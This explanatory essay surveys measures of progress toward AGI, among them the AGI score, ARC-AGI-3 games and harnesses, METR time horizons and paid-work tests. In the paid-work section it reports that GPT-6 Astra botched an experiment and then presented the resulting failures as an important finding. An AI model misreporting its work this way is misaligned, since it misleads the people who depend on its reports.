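Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a model by hand with the best questions available. They advise rewording questions in case a developer has trained the model on the originals. This makes the score harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but they accept that different graders may reach different totals. Their standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which many people with degrees have not done.

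GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning improved the most, by seven points, followed by mathematics and hearing, by six each. Vision and hearing together accounted for ten of the 30 points, because the 2023 version of GPT-4 could not process images or sound and had scored zero on both. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

Of the 43 points that GPT-5 failed to earn, 16 were in the two kinds of long-term memory. It scored zero for storage and lost all four points for avoiding made-up answers. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by a co-author of the score, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that models take without the internet. Another 16 points were in vision, hearing and working memory. In working memory, GPT-5 earned full marks for text and lost points only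 on tasks involving images, sound or a combination of media. It lost seven more points on speed and only four on reasoning and knowledge combined.

Some of those losses probably have a common cause. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test that psychologists use to measure reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott found that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in words. That suggests the models could reason about the patterns but could not see them properly. If so, poor vision would have lowered GPT-5's scores in visual processing, working memory and reasoning, and the ten abilities would be less independent in a model than their separate scores suggest.

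### What happens when the weights change

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to favour breadth. The theory of intelligence doesn't require this, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. Suppose that long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80%. Each of the nine would then count for 8.9% instead of 10%, and GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51% without any change in the model.

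Using a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, changes the result much more. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 would score 0. GPT-4, which had four zeros, would also score 0, so the total would show no progress between the two models.

These averages differ in how far they let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Adding the scores lets excellent mathematics fully offset missing memory, while multiplying them makes the average zero if any area scores zero. Real work falls somewhere in between. A system that forgets everything overnight can still translate a contract in an afternoon, but it would be very bad at managing a year-long project. The definition behind the score is stricter than the total, since it requires a system to match the adult in every area.

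Hendrycks and colleagues give much the same warning. They note that a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90% while suffering from "a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

Some of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked might be harder to gain than others, so its score of 57% also doesn't measure the share of the work already done. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could supply nearly everything the model lacked, but that memory storage, which accounts for ten of the missing points, needed a breakthrough. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

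### Does one general ability lie behind the scores?

A single score would be easier to defend if one underlying ability explained all the others. There is some evidence for this in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. One factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people in test results. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real capacity or a convenient summary of the correlations.

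Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though developers and testers had published only 42% of the possible scores. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If a single combination captures nearly all of it, one number can describe how the models differ on those tests.

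Across the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated. Nineteen models had complete scores on a core set of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation in those scores, a far stronger general factor than psychologists find in people.

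Part of the general factor's strength comes from improvement over time. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which would produce positive correlations even if the abilities were largely unrelated. Krakauer therefore estimated the trend over time for each benchmark and measured how far each model was above or below it. The first component then explained 77% of the variance, so the general factor is weaker without the trend but still clearly present.

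The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing models released around the same time. On the five core tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. On a set of four tests that excludes graduate-level science, it explained 64% among models released since September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all relied on larger models and more data, but then began to specialise, with some building models that reason at length before answering.

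That may be right, but the groups are tiny. The first two had seven models each and the last had only four, too few for the significance test that Krakauer used. No second general factor passed that test in any group large enough to run it on. The 64% therefore describes four models and is weak evidence of a trend.

Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because seven of the ten correlations between the core tests were negative after removing the general factor. This argument fails because removing the factor itself produces negative correlations. All five tests carried almost equal weight in the general factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is then above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer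 found −0.24. The remaining positive correlations, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative because they suggest at least two clusters of ability underneath the general one.

Even a very strong general factor would not mean that a model is generally intelligent in the sense that matters for AGI. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can't reveal an ability that they all lack. If every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, memory would not affect the factor. Krakauer's 90% is therefore compatible with GPT-5's zero for memory. The five core tests also did not involve sight, hearing or remembering something from last week.

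### DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy

DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), keeps the profile of abilities but has no overall score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting a wrong impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

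The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it has separate headings for attention, metacognition and social cognition. It has none for mathematics, and speed is measured alongside every faculty. For instance, a model that has trouble judging how sure it should be of an answer would show a weakness in metacognition that the AGI score captures mainly through hallucinations.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and plotting the percentage of people the system beats. They want the questions to be private, so that no model can have seen them in training, and an independent party to check the results. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, because an AI system can give very different answers to the same task on different attempts. They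 criticize earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

The human sample would represent all adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Levels of AGI instead compares a system with people skilled at the task, which is usually a harder standard to meet. A system could beat half of high-school graduates at chemistry questions without coming close to the median chemist. Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg helped write both papers, so when someone at DeepMind says "human level", it is worth checking which group they mean.

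The paper's three example profiles are of hypothetical systems, not real models. The paper says that good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It also notes that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in each faculty affects work in the real world. As of March 2026, the framework was a plan for measuring AI that had yet to be carried out.

### When a substitute does the job

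Anyone running these tests has to decide how much help to let a system use. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what they call "capability contortions", where a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. Their main example is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Users compensate for the lack of long-term memory by putting everything relevant, such as all the files of a software project, into a very large window. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is slow and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They would prefer a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

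Their other example is search. A model that looks up facts will invent fewer of them, but search hides the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of any memory of its own past interactions. They argue that anyone who mistakes such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

One can reply that a working substitute is still an ability. Burnell and colleagues were not answering this argument, but their method supports the reply. They assess what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. For memory, they want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. Krakauer goes further and compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who is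 forbidden to write anything down. Brockman's remark about keeping memories in a notepad reflects a similar view.

The reply answers half of the objection. If a system reliably recalls what its user said last month, it hardly matters to the user that the memory is in a text file, and a definition based on matching human proficiency gives no reason to lower its score. But the claim that long contexts fail over weeks is about performance, and such a failure would lower a system's score under any method, because a substitute should get credit only for as much of the job as it does.

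Tools can also make a test measure the wrong ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test on historical events, which measures only how well a system searches if it can use the internet. They suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow and giving the people in the comparison the same ones. Even then, the human level changes with the tools. A reader commenting on Todd's essay pointed out that an expert with pencil and paper is much better at mathematics than one without, and better still with mathematical software.

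GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but it seems a system that saves notes could easily handle some of the sample questions, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in an agent's harness to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100% and gave no figure. The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. To retest memory fairly on a late-2026 system, a grader would have to tell it something and wait a few weeks before asking about it.

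## What did it show when a model matched people at learning unfamiliar games?

Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score measures what a system can do at the time of the test. Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it learns, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, builds its tests around that idea. The foundation would call a system AGI if it could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do. In March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored below 1% on its newest test, ARC-AGI-3. By September, one model was learning the test's games in fewer moves than a typical successful player.

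### From puzzles to games

ARC Prize came to think that developers had achieved high scores on its earlier tests by giving their models practice. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

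The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes a way round this. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few possible puzzles are really new to it. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as bare numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model's reasoning named the correct colour for each number.

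ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

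In one game, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. This takes all four abilities that ARC Prize wants to test. The player has to explore by pressing keys to see what happens, model the rules, such as which key turns the bucket and which dips it, infer that the goal is to copy the pattern, and plan the moves to do so. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine new rules with old ones, so someone who got through the first level by luck soon gets stuck.

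### The people in the comparison

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person had one attempt per game, of up to 30 minutes, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level.

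ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each one. The typical person did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved the 25 public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of fourteen solved the hardest. The private games are harder still. The average person also fell short of 100% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, scoring 66%, according to an interview with ARC Prize in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*.

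The headline comparison in March, between humans at 100% and AI below 1%, was therefore misleading. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures were on different scales. The human figure measured whether anyone could finish, and the AI figure how efficiently one model played. OpenAI later applied the AI scale to the human game logs and estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is in line with the 42% completion rate.

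### How the score works

For each level a system completes, its score is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system took, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as the baseline would earn 50%, which ARC Prize thought too generous. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

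ARC Prize then averages the levels of each game, giving the second level twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all the games. The technical report also describes a cutoff at five times the human number of actions, set to save money. A completed level therefore can't score below 4%, so the 1% case is only an illustration.

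The technical report gives two different baselines because ARC Prize changed the rule. The report's scoring formula uses the second-best of the ten human players, but according to a later passage, official scores use the upper median. In at least one game, players had to guess at an early choice that could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best player might have been lucky. The current rule, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, takes the median of the players who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it. The official scores and the later analysis of Astra both use a median.

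At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so very efficient play on one level can now make up for a poor score on another. The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain what happened next.

### From below 1% to 100%

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (the best at launch) | 0.37% | Standard |
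| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not given |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not given |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not given |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not given |

The last four scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. For GPT-6, it lists the score from the provider adapter, so the later scores may also come from the developers' preferred settings. Another recent model, Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored under 3% on the games despite scoring 82% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

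With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The median covers only people who finished the level. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Instead, frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they have learned the rules, to use about as few actions as people. Astra kept track of the rules in a compact, code-like notation that it made up as it played.

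### What the second harness preserves

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and the brief notes in the model's visible replies. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

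The provider adapter that ARC Prize used for Astra makes the same two changes. The figures that spread in September, alongside Brockman's "AGI era" remark, were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months. With the better memory, the nearest comparison is 99.9% against Sol's 38.3%. Sol scored that 38.3% on the easier public games, so the real gap was probably wider.

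Memory also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored below 0.5%. The models often identified what a key did but failed to infer a general rule from it. They also confused the games with familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated one as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes they passed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, and that theory then ruined its attempt at the second level.

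A player who forgot their reasoning after every move might fail in much the same way, except perhaps for the confusion with Breakout. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person with its memory restored. Astra must also have been much better at working out the games. Even Astra's 62.7% was probably above the average tester's score, since people averaged an estimated 48% on an easier set.

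The memory made a large difference at every reasoning setting. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the adapter, even with reasoning turned off. Oddly, in the standard harness it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because with reasoning turned off it did more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

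### The model or the whole system?

Whether AI had matched people therefore depends on what ARC Prize was testing. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with a better memory. It reached 95% with Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report this result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They stress that they did not change the model itself, but they did rerun the games on which it had done badly and keep the better score.

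ARC Prize at first wanted to give models as little help as possible, because a harness (the software around a model) can contain its designers' intelligence. In an extreme case, the foundation built a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the games, then tested them on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such gains do not carry over to new games, but the evidence is mixed, because the game with the large gain was not one of the three used to build the harnesses.

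Chollet has since said that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness, to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter, to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

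The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. The human players remembered why they had made their last move, so a model that loses its reasoning has a disadvantage they didn't. Preserving the reasoning also gives the model no hints about the games, whereas a harness that tells the model how to approach them provides guidance the players didn't get. The players also had no computer to program, which is why ARC Prize treats a separate test, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning software, as a result for the model and its tools combined.

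ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. A very capable system would probably write itself better notes, so Astra's lower score reveals a weakness. But that weakness appears under conditions few users would choose, and a claim about what AI can do should be about the system people use. That system also needs to stay the same from task to task, because if engineers have to rebuild the harness for each new kind of problem, part of the generality comes from the engineers.

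A purpose-built harness can still be very useful. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available model, one graphics processor and no internet access. Its agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they could consult later, and Frieder did not train the model on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices combined. The entry is good evidence of what engineers can build around a modest model, but weaker evidence of how the model would handle a different kind of task.

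### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's games have a fixed format, definite goals and consistent rules, whereas real problems are often open-ended. The next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

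ARC Prize has taken two positions on AGI that are consistent, even if they could look like moving the goalposts. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI. When it later published its human data, it wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human", and offered the data as proof that AGI had not arrived. A system that cannot learn some games that people readily learn does not learn as generally as people do. Even once it can learn those games, it may still fail to learn something else.

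Astra's gain seems to have been uneven. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of tests, the same as Sol. A large improvement in general learning ability should have raised that score too, unless the index mostly measures knowledge and practised skills. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus calls the game result impressive and is pleased that Astra builds explicit models of the games, something he has long said AI needs. He thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that little is known about how Astra works. This makes it hard to rule out that Astra had practised on similar games, although the private games were designed to differ from the public ones.

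### Does it matter how much the model had to read?

Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. ARC Prize's score counts only moves in the game, so it leaves out both the training Astra had before its first game and the money spent. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, whereas the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

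If Bach's point is about cost, it is correct but has little bearing on what Astra can do. The training was expensive, but it is finished, and Astra now learns certain new games in fewer moves than most people. People who want a system that learns quickly won't much care how long its training took.

What a system started with does matter under Chollet's definition, which measures skill relative to that starting point. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make the starting points equal by using games for which outside knowledge is little help. It can't do so completely, because training may also teach general habits that help with almost any game, such as testing one guess at a time or writing rules down compactly. People also have such habits from childhood and school, along with whatever they inherited through evolution. Nobody has a good way to convert all that into an equivalent number of pages, so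 it is hard to say how much larger Astra's head start was.

Some much smaller systems show that abstract reasoning does not always require training on internet data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, helped by pattern-matchers with basic concepts built in, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 test for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Leading models score above 90% on that benchmark. The small systems come closer to Bach's idea of an efficient learner, but so far they are much less capable than the leading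 models and cover far fewer kinds of task.

Bach's objection could also be about ability. A model may need so much text because it learns by accumulating patterns. If so, it should fail at tasks that resemble nothing it has seen. Astra's success on the private games counts against this, at least for tasks that are small, orderly and quick to learn. The objection is stronger for skills that no one can learn in a single session. To learn those, a model may have to rely on the slow learning that changes its parameters, and for many skills there are far too few examples for that to work. Inefficient learning would then limit what the system could do, however much its developers spent.

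## What is still missing, if these systems are only partway to AGI?

A person can finish a game in ARC-AGI-3 in a few minutes, and everything the player needs to work out is on the screen. Most jobs last much longer and depend on things nobody has written down. People who regard today's systems as proto-AGI mostly have this difference in mind. They accept that the systems are general in range, but think they still fall short in lasting learning, reliability and independent judgement.

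Todd calls current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI". Writing when GPT-5.4 was current, he listed things it did worse than almost any human, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, and running a vending machine while someone tried to scam it. AI was also bad at learning from more than about a week of experience and at knowing how confident to be in a statement. Todd cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", which implies it had not arrived yet.

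Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship model of November 2026, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Mollick had asked it to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research. Mowshowitz thought the research was interesting and useful.

People often reply that the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right harness. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the harness yet, we don't yet have AGI. His second point is sound, but the first is hard to judge from outside because a missing harness can look like a missing skill, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

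### Learning on the job

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it, so every later request uses the same parameters. If an accountant corrects the model's treatment of a lease on Monday, the correction becomes part of the text the model is working from and affects the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation on Tuesday starts without it.

Developers could in principle keep training the model on its work, which would be continual learning in the full sense. But training on new material can damage older skills. Millions of customers also share one model, so a lesson from one company could leak to another or be wrong for it. Developers would also have to keep testing the model for safety as it changed.

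Developers have mostly worked around the problem with long context windows and notes. Models used to handle very long contexts poorly, but they have improved a lot. In one test from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model must find a particular item among eight similar ones hidden in a long text. On texts of about half a million to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%.

When the context window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction, which means summarizing what came before, but OpenAI says that each summary can lose details such as why an attempted repair failed. In Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details it didn't write down. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature in September 2026 and planned to make it the default.

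Notes can replace much of what people mean by remembering, but they are worse at replacing skill, because a lot of skill is hard to put into words. An experienced editor can improve a paragraph without being able to state the rule, and a new colleague learns to do the same by having drafts corrected for a year. A model could keep all the corrected drafts and reread them for each task, but it would have to work out the pattern again every time.

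There is some evidence that models find this difficult. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The result was cluttered, whereas Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart. Models were also generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. But one ugly graphic could also be the result of poor vision or taste. A better test would give an agent a long series of related jobs with feedback, check whether it did the fiftieth better than the first, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

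### What METR's time horizon measures

Reliability is easier to measure, and the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work on its own (METR, 2026). AI agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete.

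METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

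*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), citing METR's report on GPT-5, gives the model's time horizon in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures are old, but the gap between them helps show how AI agents fail.

If GPT-5 had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, its chance of finishing a task would halve with every 137 minutes added to the task's length. A task of *t* minutes would then succeed with probability 0.5^(*t*/137), which equals 0.8 when *t* = 137 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 44 minutes. The measured horizon for 80% success was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, given how well it did on long ones.

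This is what one would expect if some tasks were much harder for GPT-5 than others of the same length. METR has more direct evidence from tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Clustered failures make retrying less useful. If a model had an independent 50% chance on every attempt, someone who could recognise a correct answer could let it try ten times and almost always get one. GPT-5 would have solved at most about two-thirds of these tasks, however many attempts it had. But an employer who learns which tasks a model always fails can give those to people and safely leave many of the others to the model. This jaggedness counts against calling the model AGI, though the model can still be useful.

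The horizons are imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between about two and 30 minutes are all nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also makes GPT-5's 25-minute horizon uncertain, since small changes in its success rate could have changed that figure a lot. METR's observation about the thirds is better evidence of clustering than the calculation is.

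*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the speed at which the horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation.

METR also ran short of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Comparing the strongest models of 2026 on this scale therefore means little, unless the comparison uses the longer tasks METR has since added.

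A horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can do a typical professional's workday. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. The people in the comparison were also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An employee who has spent years with a company's software would often be much quicker, and a model without lasting learning cannot build up that advantage. The tests leave out this advantage, so they probably make AI look closer to replacing experienced staff than it is.

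### Paid work

Other tests are meant to reproduce paid work. Agents' Last Exam covers fields chosen by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer and gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI published these scores when it released Astra, along with results from AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. A dash means OpenAI gave no score.

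| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | – | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | – | 72.6% |

Astra scored more than twice as high as Sol on AutomationBench, but less than six points higher on Agents' Last Exam. Astra has the highest listed score on all three tests in OpenAI's table, but the table has no score on two of them for Fable 5.1, one of Astra's strongest rivals.

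Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. They argue that because AI's effects are very uneven, anyone tracking the best models should test them where they will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, despite being weak at software engineering. This result is useful for someone deciding which model to buy, but it is limited evidence about AGI, because a test of generality has to include work that AI is not especially suited to.

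Epoch's test is much narrower, but it comes closest to measuring whether an AI could keep a job. Hong and colleagues took tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the models' work by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

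Hong and colleagues call 65% a failure, because someone would have to find and correct the remaining faults. They also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but presenting the result as a discovery is more serious, because a manager who did not check the details would have believed it.

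Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including the two in the title. None met the standard for employees on any task. The test is slightly biased towards that result, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

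Whole freelance projects have been harder still for AI, at least until recently. A reader's comment beneath Hong and colleagues' article cites the Remote Labor Index, which tested AI agents on 240 real projects from 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed files. These results date from GPT-5's time, so they are weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would do. But GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which shows that a system can do much better on tests than on whole projects.

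AI companies see a similar difference internally. In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from general test scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

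Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. That may be true of forecasts that apply METR's trend directly to real research. It is a weaker criticism of METR, which expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work and has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Naam's long horizons are also estimates based on other test scores, not METR measurements. Still, a thirtyfold gap is far too large to ignore when using a time horizon to argue that AI can do a job.

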